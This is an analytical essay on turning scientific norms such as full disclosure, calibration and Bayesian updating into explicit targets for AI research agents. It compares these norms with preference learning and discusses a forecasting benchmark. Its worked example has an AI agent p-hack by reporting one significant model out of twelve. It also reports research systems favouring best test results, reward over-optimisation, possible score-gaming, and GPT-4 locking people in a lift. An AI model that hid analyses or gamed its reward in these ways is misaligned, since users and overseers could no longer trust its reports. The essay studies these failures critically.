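# Specifying the norms of scientific inquiry as explicit targets for AI systems

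## What scientific norms are and what it means to make them a target

An epistemic norm is a standard for forming, testing and stating beliefs. Science has many, such as reporting unfavorable results and preferring the simpler of two theories that fit the data equally well. Developers now build AI systems that carry out research, and some researchers want these norms written down in advance as explicit targets, so that developers can train or test the systems against them. Thais, Trotta and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *AI for Science Needs Scientific Alignment*. They reason that the literature on philosophy and method already sets out most of the norms of science, whereas general human preferences are hard to specify cleanly.

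Suppose a school district gives an AI research agent a dataset and asks whether a tutoring programme raised test scores. The agent fits twelve statistical models, which differ in the pupils they include, the test they count and the background variables they adjust for. Eleven find no significant effect and one gives a p-value of 0.03. The agent reports only that one. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the programme had no effect and the model's other assumptions hold. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. If the programme had no effect and the twelve tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. The agent's models use overlapping data, so the chance here is lower, but it is still above the 5% that a reader of the report would assume.

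The agent's arithmetic is correct, and the model it chose may be defensible, but it broke a norm by not reporting the other analyses it tried. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes this practice, known as p-hacking, as trying the many reasonable choices in an analysis one after another until a significant result turns up, then reporting only that one. The American Statistical Association has a principle against it, published in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), that researchers should disclose the number of hypotheses they explored, their decisions about data collection, every statistical analysis they conducted and every p-value they computed.

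A statistician who reads that principle knows roughly what to do, but an AI agent also needs to be told what counts as an analysis. It could be unclear whether to include a model that crashed halfway, a second run after the agent fixed a bug, or a chart the agent drew before it settled on an outcome variable. The chart matters because the principle applies whenever a researcher chooses what to present after seeing results, even without a formal series of tests. A version for an agent might be quite specific and still not cover the chart, as in this example: "List every model you fitted to any outcome variable, including abandoned ones, with its estimate and p-value. Name the one you chose, and state whether you chose it before or after seeing the results."

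### Four kinds of norm

The tutoring report violates a standard of method and evidence. These standards govern how researchers collect data, analyse them and report their findings. Examples include full disclosure and preregistration, in which researchers file their analysis plan before they see the data so that they cannot later choose an analysis for the results it gives.

Rules of inference, by contrast, fix how far a given piece of evidence should move a belief. Under Bayes' rule, if a result is four times as probable under hypothesis A as under hypothesis B, the odds on A against B rise fourfold. Machines have followed rules of this kind for some time. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a laboratory robot for yeast genetics that selected experiments to discriminate among competing hypotheses, carried them out and used the results to revise the hypotheses'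 probabilities. A correct rule of inference does not protect against a bad standard of method, because it can still give the wrong answer if it receives only one result out of twelve.

Scientists use criteria for comparing theories when more than one theory fits the evidence. Suppose two models predict the pupils' scores equally well, one with three adjustable quantities and the other with thirty. Most scientists would choose the smaller model for its simplicity. They also value accuracy, scope and fit with what they already know, and a theory can do better on one of these criteria but worse on another.

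Other norms belong to the research community and govern how scientists treat one another's claims. The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic list of four in *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942). Universalism requires scientists to judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whoever makes it. "Communism" makes findings the common property of the community and requires scientists to share them fully and openly. Disinterestedness requires them to put the advance of knowledge ahead of private gain, and organized skepticism requires them to withhold acceptance until a claim has survived scrutiny. Merton distinguished these four norms from technical ones such as logical consistency. He held that scientists follow the four because they work, but also because they believe them to be right and good.

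The kinds of norms overlap, since leaving out eleven analyses also breaches Merton's norm of communism, which is directly opposed to secrecy. But the community norms are hard to specify. Merton wrote that nobody had codified them, and he inferred them from scientists' habits, writings and indignation at offenders. Hillmert (2021), in *Normative Structure of Social Science*, finds it far from evident that practice in Merton's day fully matched these norms, so a system that imitates scientists' conduct may not acquire them. Scientists also follow the norms partly because of sanctions. A scientist who fabricates data risks a career and a reputation, as Thais and colleagues point out, and an AI system risks neither.

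### Language models, training and research agents

Most current research agents run on a large language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next fragment. Repeatedly picking a fragment and adding it to the text produces sentences, computer code or a whole report. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers (the weights) so that the fragments that came next in that text receive higher probabilities. The model learns to reproduce both good and bad patterns in the text. One bad pattern is that published papers seldom mention the analyses that went nowhere.

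Fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Training on a few thousand reports that disclose every analysis, for instance, would make the model more likely to produce such reports. Reinforcement learning doesn't need such examples. The model produces many answers to a task, a person, program or another model gives each one a numerical score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In preference learning, the signal comes from people choosing between pairs of answers. Training depends only on the scores or choices it receives, so if graders score a clean report above a messy but honest one, it favours clean reports, whatever the developer intended.

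A research agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The surrounding software, called the scaffold, supplies the task. The model writes a command, such as code that fits a regression. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the text the model reads, and the model then writes the next command. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a fully autonomous research agent must be able to search the literature, form testable hypotheses, design and run experiments, analyse the data, write up the findings, and detect failed experiments and retry them. King distinguishes such systems from assistants that work under close human direction, and reserves the name "AI Scientist" for systems that also revise their hypotheses or theories as results come in.

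Agents make p-hacking fast and cheap. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had each agent fit ten candidate models in each of ten rounds, then select one of the hundred for its final report. An analysis took roughly 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. But every command goes through the scaffold, so a developer can keep a complete log of what the agent tried. A human analyst who spends a month with a dataset rarely leaves a comparable record.

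### The forms a target can take

A specification states what an AI system should do, and developers use it to build the system or to judge it. It can be a principle written in words. Thais and colleagues propose a scientific constitution, a list of principles by which a model is to judge and revise its own answers, with entries such as "conclusions should be traceable to evidence and reasoning". A developer can also put a principle in the agent's instructions without changing the model's weights. Such principles are easy to write, but their effects are hard to predict. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents built forecasting models and judged whether their forecasts would beat a simple historical average. Adding one sentence that named a 5% significance level reduced false positives in the three commercial agents, but it also made them miss more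 real effects.

A scoring guide breaks the norm into questions for a grader, who may be a person or another model. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) reports a bias toward the best test result in two open-source research systems and includes such a guide for a language model that audits research projects. The grader is told to look for test results far above the training and validation results, any explanation of the gap, weak figures omitted from the report, and logs of several runs of which only the best was reported. The printed guide then ends by asking whether the paper involves data leakage, a different fault. This is presumably a copying error, but a grader that took the question literally would check for the wrong fault. When the grader's score is fed back into training, it becomes a rubric reward.

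Some norms can be written as formulas. The simplest correction for multiple tests divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 12 tests, the threshold drops from 0.05 to about 0.004, and the tutoring result of 0.03 no longer passes. This only works if the agent reports the number of tests honestly. Miao and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't depend on the author's count. Their m-value is the chance that an analysis picked at random from the plausible ones would give a result at least as extreme as the published one. They estimate it by having AI agents sample and log many plausible analyses of the same data. When they applied it to a study in which 42 human teams had analysed one immigration dataset, 13.5% of the reported analyses fell in the most extreme 5% of the range. Someone still has to decide which analyses are plausible enough to include in the sample.

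An automatic check is a program that passes or fails a piece of work. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, comes with scripts that recompute 52 numerical claims from the released data and compare the results with the printed values. This kind of check is exact but narrow, and the tutoring report would pass it because its one number is right.

### Four questions to ask of any norm

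Four questions help decide whether a norm can serve as a target. They are a working guide with no official standing in the field.

*Can people state the norm without leaving its key term undefined?* "Report all relevant analyses" fails because the agent must decide what is "relevant". The statisticians' demand that every analysis be reported does much better, despite the trouble with crashed runs and charts. Thais and colleagues suggest a principle that claims should be consistent with established findings or be flagged as disagreeing with them. That may be clear enough in a settled field, but in a contested one the dispute is over which findings are established.

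*Do competent people who apply the norm agree?* Miao and colleagues had reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics or related fields assess 40 of their agents' analyses, with three reviewers per analysis. They asked whether any methodological error was serious enough that nobody should trust the estimate. Agreement between pairs of reviewers averaged 0.30, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The reviewers worked from structured summaries about as detailed as a typical publication, so missing detail may explain part of the disagreement. Even so, rewarding a system based on one such reviewer's verdicts would train it toward that reviewer's personal threshold for a serious error.

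Whether anyone can check compliance with a norm depends on the records available. Luo and colleagues tested their grader on 200 cases, half of which contained selective reporting. From the paper alone, it classified 53.5% correctly, where guessing would give 50%. With logs and code, it classified 70% correctly, catching 67% of the bad cases, up from 32%, and raising false alarms about as often as before. A stronger model might do better with the logs, but no grader can reliably find in a paper what the paper leaves out. Preregistration records can also mislead. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* points out that once a language model is public, a researcher who uses it as an instrument can run the analysis, look at the result and revise the analysis before filing a plan. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026), on agents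 that help companies compare versions of a product, reports that rules are enforced where the agent's output passes through code the designers control. An instruction in a file that the agent never loads has no effect and triggers no warning. The same team now audits finished sessions for attempts to search across metrics or time windows for statistical significance.

A norm may stop serving its purpose once developers optimise a system for it. Goodhart's law holds that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. Thais and colleagues cite GNoME, a system optimised to predict stable crystals, whose output materials scientists have described as largely impossible to synthesise. Disclosure has similar weaknesses. A reward for listing analyses could produce a list of four hundred trivial variants that hides the twelve analyses that mattered, and a reward for reporting negative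 results could produce agents that give up early. The second concern has already arisen in practice. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), reviewers of the logs and code found no hidden or misrepresented results, and the agents had dropped marketable claims in favour of negative ones. Some collaborators still argued that settling on a negative result too soon was close to gaming the score.

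Which scientific norms do well enough on these four questions to serve as explicit targets for AI systems? If a norm fails, or philosophers of science disagree about what it requires, what should specification writers use instead?

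## Scientific norms compared with human preferences

The usual alternative to a written norm is preference learning, which trains a model on people's choices between answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the best-known version, RLHF, as a way to solve problems that are hard to specify because people often cannot express their preferences. Thais and colleagues' contrast between scientific norms and human preferences depends on how this method works and where it falls short.

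### From choices to a trained model

RLHF starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. The developer collects pairs of answers to the same prompt, and graders mark the answer they prefer in each pair. Suppose the prompt is the school district's question about tutoring. One answer is a clean report giving only the significant result, and the other is a full report listing all twelve analyses. Of 100 graders, 73 prefer the clean report.

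The next step turns these choices into scores. Developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each answer a number, its reward R. The chance that a grader prefers answer A to answer B then depends on the two rewards. *RENEW* (2026), a paper on improving simulated environments with human feedback, gives the formula in this form:

P(A over B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

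Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(R_A) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B))), so the probability depends only on the difference between the rewards. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, 1 gives 73%, and 2 gives 88%.

A second program, the reward model, learns to assign these numbers. Its penalty for each grader's choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave that choice. If it starts by giving both reports the same reward, its average penalty over the 100 graders is 0.693. With a gap of 1 in favour of the clean report, the penalty falls to 0.583. With a gap of 2 it rises to 0.667, because the reward model now gives too low a probability to the choices of the 27 graders who disagreed. Training therefore settles on a gap of about 1. A real reward model fits many such pairs at once, and then scores answers that no grader has seen.

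Finally, the developer trains the original model, now called the policy, to write answers with high rewards. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025), a paper on training algorithms, states the usual objective as the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, with the strength of the penalty set by a number called β. If only two reports are possible, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of the clean report by exp(gap/β). If the starting model writes the clean report 40% of the time, the trained model writes it 83% of the time with β at 0.5 and more than 99.99% of the time with β at 0.1. At the lower value, the model almost never writes the full report, which 27 graders preferred.

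The penalty exists because the reward is only a proxy for what people want. Lambert warns that training can over-optimise the reward, so that it keeps rising after the answers have stopped improving.

### What the choices leave open

The formula doesn't account for who the graders are, and the 27 who preferred the full report may have been the only ones with training in statistics. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that RLHF on choices pooled from many graders is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its place in the voters' rankings. Voting is a poor way to find out whether an analysis is sound, though it is reasonable for choices such as where to eat.

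The formula also puts every answer on a single scale. Tan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may neither prefer one option nor find the two equally good. Graders can often record a tie, but a tie doesn't describe this case. If the two options were exactly equal, a small improvement to one would settle the choice, but here it might not. Scientists can face a similar choice between a theory that predicts better and one that explains more. A single scale also rules out circular preferences, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) points out. If graders prefer report A to B, B to C and C to A, no three numbers can reproduce their choices.

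For science, the most serious gap is between approval and accuracy. The data record that a grader chose the clean report, whether or not the choice was good. A grader who sees only the two reports may not realise that the clean one leaves anything out. Thais and colleagues blame this kind of training for sycophancy, in which a model agrees with the user at the expense of accuracy.

Some researchers treat standards of evidence as a matter of preference. In *Epistemic Alignment*, Clark, Shen and colleagues (2025) describe each user by a profile that includes a number between 0 and 1 for how the user weighs false information against missing information. A system is misaligned when its profile is too far from the user's. This makes sense for some choices, since a doctor checking a drug dose and a novelist looking for ideas can reasonably want different levels of caution. But the number of analyses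 an agent ran is a fact that doesn't depend on any user's profile. Clark and colleagues accept that fitting answers to users has limits and name sycophancy as a risk.

### Standards that fit a role

Tan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong target. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a preference is evidence of what someone values. For example, a grader might choose a report because it is more novel, which they judge by comparing it with what the field already knows. The recorded choice doesn't include that reasoning, so a model trained on such choices may extend them to new cases in ways the grader would reject.

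Tan and colleagues also note that developers usually ask graders how well an answer follows the instructions or whether it is harmful, and seldom which answer they would personally like to receive. They call the graders' replies "goodness-of-a-kind" judgements and argue that RLHF already teaches models a standard. In their view, developers should choose that standard to suit the system's role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, for example, while a general assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant, which includes admitting uncertainty about what the user wants and leaving hard choices to the user. Tan and colleagues still accept a single reward for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost.

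A research agent's role is close to a scientist's, so on this argument the norms of science are the natural standard for it. The argument leaves open whether anyone can write those norms down and who sets them. Tan and colleagues want everyone with a stake to negotiate the standards. Where no agreement exists, they would use norms that people would hypothetically agree on, which a developer would have to guess. The guess is easy for disclosure, since few statisticians would defend hiding eleven analyses. It is much harder when the question is whether the district should expand the programme on the strength of one p-value of 0.03.

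### The case against copying behaviour

Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, go further and advise against training a system on observed human behaviour where this is avoidable. Instead of this "empirical alignment", they propose "prescriptive alignment", which uses rules that people set in advance.

Their objections are statistical. Developers usually observe the behaviour of a self-selected sample, and collecting more data from the same kind of people doesn't remove the bias. Graders have also read answers from earlier AI systems, which may have changed what they consider a good answer.

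Another objection is that people break rules they believe in. Most people agree that someone who prefers x to y and y to z should prefer x to z, but in experiments they often violate this rule, especially when there are many options. Rodemann and colleagues describe a procedure that prevents these violations. After each answer, it fills in every preference that follows from the answers so far and skips those questions. The results are always consistent but can still be wrong, because a careless choice between x and y can lead the procedure to fill in other pairs incorrectly.

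They support their case with text from GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model, produced by two methods of picking the next word. The first method scored higher on similarity to human writing, by 87 to 83, but the second scored higher on two stated criteria, coherence and variety, by 90 to 82. Human evaluators also favoured the second method. About two thirds found its text more coherent, and roughly 60% found it more fluent. So imitating human writing can be a poor way to produce what readers want. But the experiment doesn't show that rules are better than preferences, because it relied on readers' preferences to decide which measure was right.

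Rodemann and colleagues worry especially about scientific discovery, because a system that learns from people may inherit the limits of their perspective. They point to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without human examples and became stronger than a version trained on human games. But Go has exact rules for who wins, and a research agent has no comparable way to determine whether a theory is true. Rodemann and colleagues acknowledge that human feedback has improved models at specific tasks, and that their worry about discovery could count against aligning AI with people by any method, including their own.

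### Five norms for science

Thais and colleagues propose prescriptive targets for science. They hold that science aims at understanding, which includes being able to say why something happened and what would have happened in other circumstances. AlphaFold, which predicts the folded shapes of proteins, falls short because it doesn't show how proteins fold. They draw on the philosophy of science to list five norms for AI systems. The right-hand column below applies each norm to the tutoring report.

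| Norm | What it requires | In the tutoring report |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability | A chain of inference from the evidence to the claim | Explain how the agent got from twelve models to one |
| Coherence | Consistency within the work and with existing knowledge, or a clear flag where they conflict | Say whether earlier studies of tutoring found similar effects |
| Verifiability | Results that others can check against nature and prior knowledge | Supply the data and code, and predict what a second district should find |
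| Calibration | Accurate statements of uncertainty, carried through every model in a chain | Allow for the eleven other models when stating the uncertainty |
| Intelligibility | Explanations of what drives a result, how changes would alter it and where it stops applying | Show which pupils and which tests produce the effect |

They argue for writing such norms down because developers otherwise optimise proxies, which for research agents have included acceptance at conferences. Written principles are also easier to audit than values implicit in thousands of choices. They argue that science suits this approach because its norms are "already largely articulated", whereas general human preferences "resist clean specification".

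### How far the contrast holds

A written norm can mean different things to the people who apply it. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) gave the language model GPT-4 Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics and put it in charge of an imaginary lift during an epidemic. The first law forbids a robot from injuring a human or, through inaction, letting one come to harm. When a couple asked to go to the lobby despite a lockdown, the model locked them in the lift to keep them safe. It later released them, reasoning that keeping them there risked more harm, which is also a possible reading of the law.

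The five norms are similarly open to interpretation. An analysis might be intelligible to a statistician but meaningless to the school district that asked for it, and the norm doesn't specify whose understanding matters. He and colleagues note that vague wording helps legislators agree on a law, because each can read a preferred meaning into it. Some of the apparent agreement on scientific norms may have the same cause. Researchers would need to measure how often trained people agree when they apply a written research standard, but the low agreement among Miao and colleagues' reviewers suggests they may often disagree.

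He and colleagues tested two remedies for ambiguous rules on 5,000 scenarios drawn from real conversations with chatbots. One rewrote the rules, and the other told the judging models which method of interpretation to use. Both made the judgements more consistent, but consistent judgements can still be wrong, since models with similar training may share the same misreading.

The contrast with general preferences is also weaker than it looks, because developers of general-purpose models write their principles down too. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI has the Model Spec. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, observe that Claude's original constitution contained conflicting values and little guidance on resolving them, a weakness that the revised version is meant to fix. The Model Spec ranks its rules in a "chain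 of command". Thais and colleagues leave open how a scientific constitution should handle conflicts between principles, which the general documents already address.

Their contrast confuses the subject of a norm with the way a developer conveys it. Developers can put general values into written principles, and they can teach scientific norms through experts' choices between reports. Precision also varies within both subjects. "Report every p-value you computed" is more precise than "be helpful", but a ban on revealing someone's home address is more precise than "be intelligible". Science does have a large body of detailed rules for particular tasks, such as the statisticians' principle on disclosure. The claim that its norms are already articulated is convincing for those rules but much less so for the five broad norms.

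Scientists also depart from their stated norms. Thais and colleagues acknowledge the replicability crisis, the discovery that many published results do not hold up when other researchers repeat the work. They also cite a count of more than 100 invented references in 51 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Models pick up such habits from published work, so there is good reason to state the norms separately, and this partly supports Thais and colleagues. But they also endorse the philosopher Michael Strevens's view that science produces reliable knowledge from flawed and biased people because its institutions make them settle disputes with evidence. If he is right, some of what makes science work is a property of the community, and a developer can't obtain it by giving each agent a list of virtues. Thais and colleagues accept this and call for reforms to institutions alongside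 changes to AI systems.

Preference learning can pass on skills that nobody has put into words, which a written list cannot do. An experienced statistician may see that something is wrong with an analysis before being able to say what. Thais and colleagues themselves stress that young scientists learn things from their supervisors that appear in no textbook. If experts compare pairs of analyses, a reward model may learn some of this skill. It may also learn habits the experts would disown, such as a preference for longer answers, which Lambert lists among the known problems of RLHF. The experts' choices alone don't show which of the two the model has learned.

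### Whether general alignment is enough

General principles of AI design already call for systems that are robust, interpretable, controllable and ethical, and those qualities are useful in a laboratory too. Thais and colleagues argue that science still needs its own targets, because a general standard and a scientific one can use the same word but require different things. For example, an explanation that satisfies a customer may not satisfy a physicist. They add that judging whether a result is meaningful or a mistake takes what the philosopher Thomas Kuhn called "reasonable agreement" among experts, which can be specific to one field or even one kind of measurement.

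The reply makes a good case that an agent can be polite, harmless and honest in conversation and still analyse data badly. But it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the norms of science are largely written down. If experts have to decide what counts as an error separately for each kind of measurement, much of the standard depends on their judgement. The paper also reports no experiment comparing a model trained on scientific norms with a well-aligned general model, so it is unknown how much the special targets would add.

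Another possible objection is that developers could build a narrow tool for each scientific task and do without a shared framework. Thais and colleagues answer that someone still needs standards to decide whether each tool works well. They are right, but astronomers alone could set the standards for a tool that measures galaxies. The case for a shared list is therefore mostly practical, since it saves each field from starting from scratch.

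### Targets taken from law

Thais and colleagues compare their proposal to legal alignment, which seeks to take targets for AI systems from law. Kolt and colleagues describe three ways to do this. An AI system can follow the content of the law, for instance by respecting copyright when it builds a website. It can use lawyers' methods of interpretation to apply a rule to a new case. Developers can also borrow legal structures, such as the rule that an agent must sometimes ask for clarification before acting on someone's behalf.

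Kolt and colleagues are drawn to law mainly for its legitimacy. In a democracy, laws come from public procedures that citizens can influence, whereas companies write their own specifications. Science has no legislature, and its norms get their authority largely from the results they produce. Specification writers can therefore justify scientific norms by their results, a justification that law lacks. For example, they can justify the disclosure rule by pointing to the false positives that selective reporting produces.

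Law has an advantage over scientific norms when people disagree about what a rule means. A court can decide the question, and its decision guides later cases, whereas one journal reviewer's reading of "traceable" doesn't bind the next. Anyone who writes a specification for a research agent therefore has to choose an interpretation, much as Kolt and colleagues say developers must choose a jurisdiction and a method of reading the law.

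Kolt and colleagues describe law as a "lower bound", because a system can obey every law and still behave badly. Scientific norms may also be most useful as a lower bound. An agent that discloses all twelve analyses of the tutoring data has met an important standard, even if the test scores were a poor measure of what the pupils learned.

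## Norms that can be written as formulas

Some scientific norms are exact enough for a program to apply. These include formulas for scoring a stated probability, updating a belief on new evidence and choosing the next experiment. They contain no vague terms such as "intelligible" or "relevant", so they should be the easiest norms to turn into targets.

### Scoring a stated probability

A forecaster is well calibrated if the claims it gives a 70% chance turn out true about 70% of the time. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, gives forecasters a reason to report their probabilities honestly. The penalty is (p − θ)², where p is the stated probability and θ is 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if false.

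Suppose there is a 0.7 chance that tutoring will raise test scores in a second school district. Under a squared-error penalty, an agent that reports 0.7 incurs 0.09 if scores rise and 0.49 if they don't, so its average penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. An agent that reports 0.9 incurs 0.01 or 0.81, which averages 0.25. Overstating confidence lowers the penalty by 0.08 if scores rise but raises it by 0.32 if they don't. In general, if the true chance is q and the agent reports p, the average penalty is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The agent can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when p equals q.

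Statisticians call a scoring rule proper when stating one's real belief gives the best average score. Some plausible rules are not proper. If the penalty were simply the distance between p and θ, a forecaster whose real belief was 0.7 would receive an average penalty of 0.42 for reporting it, but only 0.30 for claiming certainty. A model trained on that rule would learn to claim certainty. Another proper rule sets the penalty to minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, which is the same penalty used to train the reward model in RLHF.

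Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. If half the claims in a set are true, a forecaster that assigns 0.5 to every claim is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the reader tell which claims are true, and its Brier score is 0.25. A calibrated forecaster that assigns 0.8 to half the claims and 0.2 to the rest gets a better score, 0.16. So the Brier score also rewards discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to true claims than to false ones.

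Proper scoring rules work well as targets because two people who score the same forecasts get the same number, and a forecaster gains nothing by misstating its beliefs. But the developer has to choose the questions, because an agent that chose its own could stick to near-certain ones. The rules also need an outcome to compare with the forecast. A forecast of students' test scores can be checked at the end of the school year, but for many theories no single result will ever settle whether they are true.

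### Updating a belief

Bayes' rule has a simple form when it uses odds instead of probabilities:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose the school district initially thinks there is a 20% chance that tutoring works, or odds of 1 to 4. A study then finds a significant effect. If an effective programme would produce such a result 60% of the time and a useless one 5%, the Bayes factor is 12. Multiplying the original odds by 12 gives odds of 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

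The evidence is weaker if the agent ran twelve analyses and reported only the significant one. It then shows only that at least one of the twelve came out significant. If the analyses were independent, this would happen 46% of the time with a useless programme and almost always with an effective one. The Bayes factor is therefore only about 2.2, and the district's belief rises to 35%. Disclosing the eleven non-significant results would lower that belief further.

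The statistician I. J. Good called the logarithm of the Bayes factor the weight of evidence. Multiplying the base-10 logarithm by ten gives the weight in decibans, so a Bayes factor of 10 is 10 decibans and a factor of 2 is about 3. The weights of successive pieces of evidence add up if each is calculated given the earlier evidence, and the total doesn't depend on the order in which the evidence arrives.

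### Choosing the next experiment

A third formula ranks experiments by how much they should reduce uncertainty. It measures uncertainty as entropy, in bits. For a hypothesis with probability p, the entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy of a yes-or-no question is 1 bit when the probability of a yes is 0.5, and 0 when the answer is certain. The expected information gain of an experiment is the entropy before it is run minus the average entropy after the result.

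Suppose the district's belief is at 50%. A large trial would move it to either 90% or 10%, with equal probability. Both leave an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the expected gain is 0.53 bits. A small survey of teachers would move the belief to 60% or 40%, for a gain of 0.03 bits, so the rule selects the trial. The rule ignores cost unless someone adds a term for it. It also relies on the agent's own forecast of the possible results, so an agent with poor beliefs will choose poor experiments.

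### A test on biological evidence

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, applied all three formulas to language models. Most of the team work at Edison Scientific, a company in San Francisco. Their benchmark, EDB-Bio, shows a model a hypothesis and up to 16 results from related experiments, then asks for the probability that a hidden experiment supports the hypothesis. It has 96,000 training cases and 6,000 test cases, divided equally among three fields:

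- **Drug effects:** whether a drug raises or lowers the activity of a gene in a line of cancer cells.
- **Gene dependency:** whether a line of cancer cells needs a particular gene to grow, which researchers test by disabling the gene.
- **Human genetics:** whether a genetic variant shifts a trait, such as a blood measurement, in a stated direction.

In one test case, the hypothesis is that the cancer drug encorafenib raises the activity of a gene called LINC00342 in a line of stomach or oesophagus cells. The model's input includes results showing that the drug lowered the gene's activity in a lung line and raised it by a similar amount in a skin line. It also includes a result showing that a different drug had no clear effect in the target line, and three unrelated results. The hidden experiment supported the hypothesis.

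The benchmark contains equal numbers of supported and unsupported hypotheses, so always answering 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25. In these results from Igoe and colleagues, the two leading commercial models did worse. The calibration gap is the average difference between the stated probabilities and how often the hypotheses were supported. The ranking score is the chance that a supported hypothesis gets a higher probability than an unsupported one.

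| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration gap | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3, answering at once | 0.334 | 0.310 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3, reasoning first | 0.297 | 0.270 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.260 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.239 | 0.75 |
| Ibis0, reasoning first | 0.207 | 0.033 | 0.73 |
| Ibis0, answering at once | 0.193 | 0.032 | 0.77 |
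| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 0.066 | 0.82 |

The untrained models ranked hypotheses fairly well but stated probabilities that were too low, partly because of the benchmark's design. In the original drug and gene-dependency data, fewer than one measurement in ten is positive, so a low probability would be sensible for a hypothesis picked at random, but the benchmark raises that share to half. Claude Opus 5 did beat the constant forecast in human genetics, where the source catalogue consists mainly of positive findings.

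Igoe and colleagues tried telling the models to start from a probability of 0.5. This improved calibration modestly but made the rankings worse. Training worked better. The three Ibis0 models are based on Qwen3, an open model with 30 billion parameters. Two learned by reinforcement with a reward of 1 − (p − θ)², which is one minus the Brier score. The third is a classifier that gives a number directly instead of writing it as text, and it learned from the logarithmic penalty. All three beat the constant forecast in every field.

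Much of their advantage over the commercial models comes from the scale of the probabilities. When the team rescaled and shifted each model's answers to fit known outcomes, Claude Opus 5 improved from 0.277 to 0.200, while the classifier improved only from 0.177 to 0.171. The classifier stayed ahead because it also ranked hypotheses better. But rescaling requires known outcomes from the same field, which an agent working on a new kind of experiment wouldn't have.

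The labels in EDB-Bio depend on conventional cut-offs. A drug result counts as support only if the change exceeds 0.5 on a logarithmic scale and the adjusted p-value is below 0.05. In the encorafenib case, the fall in the lung line measured 0.473 and the rise in the skin line 0.535, so only the rise passed the 0.5 cut-off, although the changes were similar in size. The hidden result was inconclusive for most of the "not supported" hypotheses, about 67% for drugs and 85% in the other two fields. So the models learned to predict whether an experiment would pass its field's threshold, which is different from whether the hypothesis is true.

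### Good forecasts without good reasoning

A model can score well on final forecasts and still weigh individual results badly. Igoe and colleagues compared the size of each change in belief with the change that the outcomes justified. All the models overreacted, and Qwen3's updates were about eight times too large when it answered at once. The version of Ibis0 that answers at once came closest to the right size. The classifier made the best forecasts, but its updates were more than twice the right size. Random variation between answers exaggerates the overreaction of the models that write their answers as text, but not that of the classifier, which has no such variation.

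The classifier also gave extra weight to results that came early in the list, which violates Bayes' rule. In human genetics, it gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.73 before seeing any evidence, and 16 results raised this by only 0.05. Igoe and colleagues attribute the high starting probability to genetic variants that tend to occur together, which makes some test cases resemble training cases. A proper scoring rule can't separate such knowledge from skill at weighing evidence, because it scores only the final probability.

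To test whether the skill carries over between fields, the team trained classifiers on two fields and tested them on the third. The classifiers kept 58–86% of the improvement in calibration but essentially none of the improvement in discrimination. Their Brier scores were 0.234 for gene dependency, 0.254 for drugs and 0.299 for human genetics. Always answering 0.5 scores 0.25, so the classifiers did worse than that in two of the three fields. Even the calibration result may not generalise, because all three fields have the same artificial balance of supported and unsupported hypotheses.

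The team also used the models to choose experiments from a list of 16. Ibis0 gained 0.155 bits from its first choice with the formula for expected information gain. Models that just named the most informative experiment gained at most 0.062 bits, and Ibis0 did no better than the others this way, so the benefit came from computing the formula explicitly. But the team measured the gain with the same classifier that supplied the formula's probabilities, which favours the formula. The method only slightly outperformed Claude Opus 5 on a more independent measure, the probability given to the correct answer.

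### Bayesian belief as the whole target

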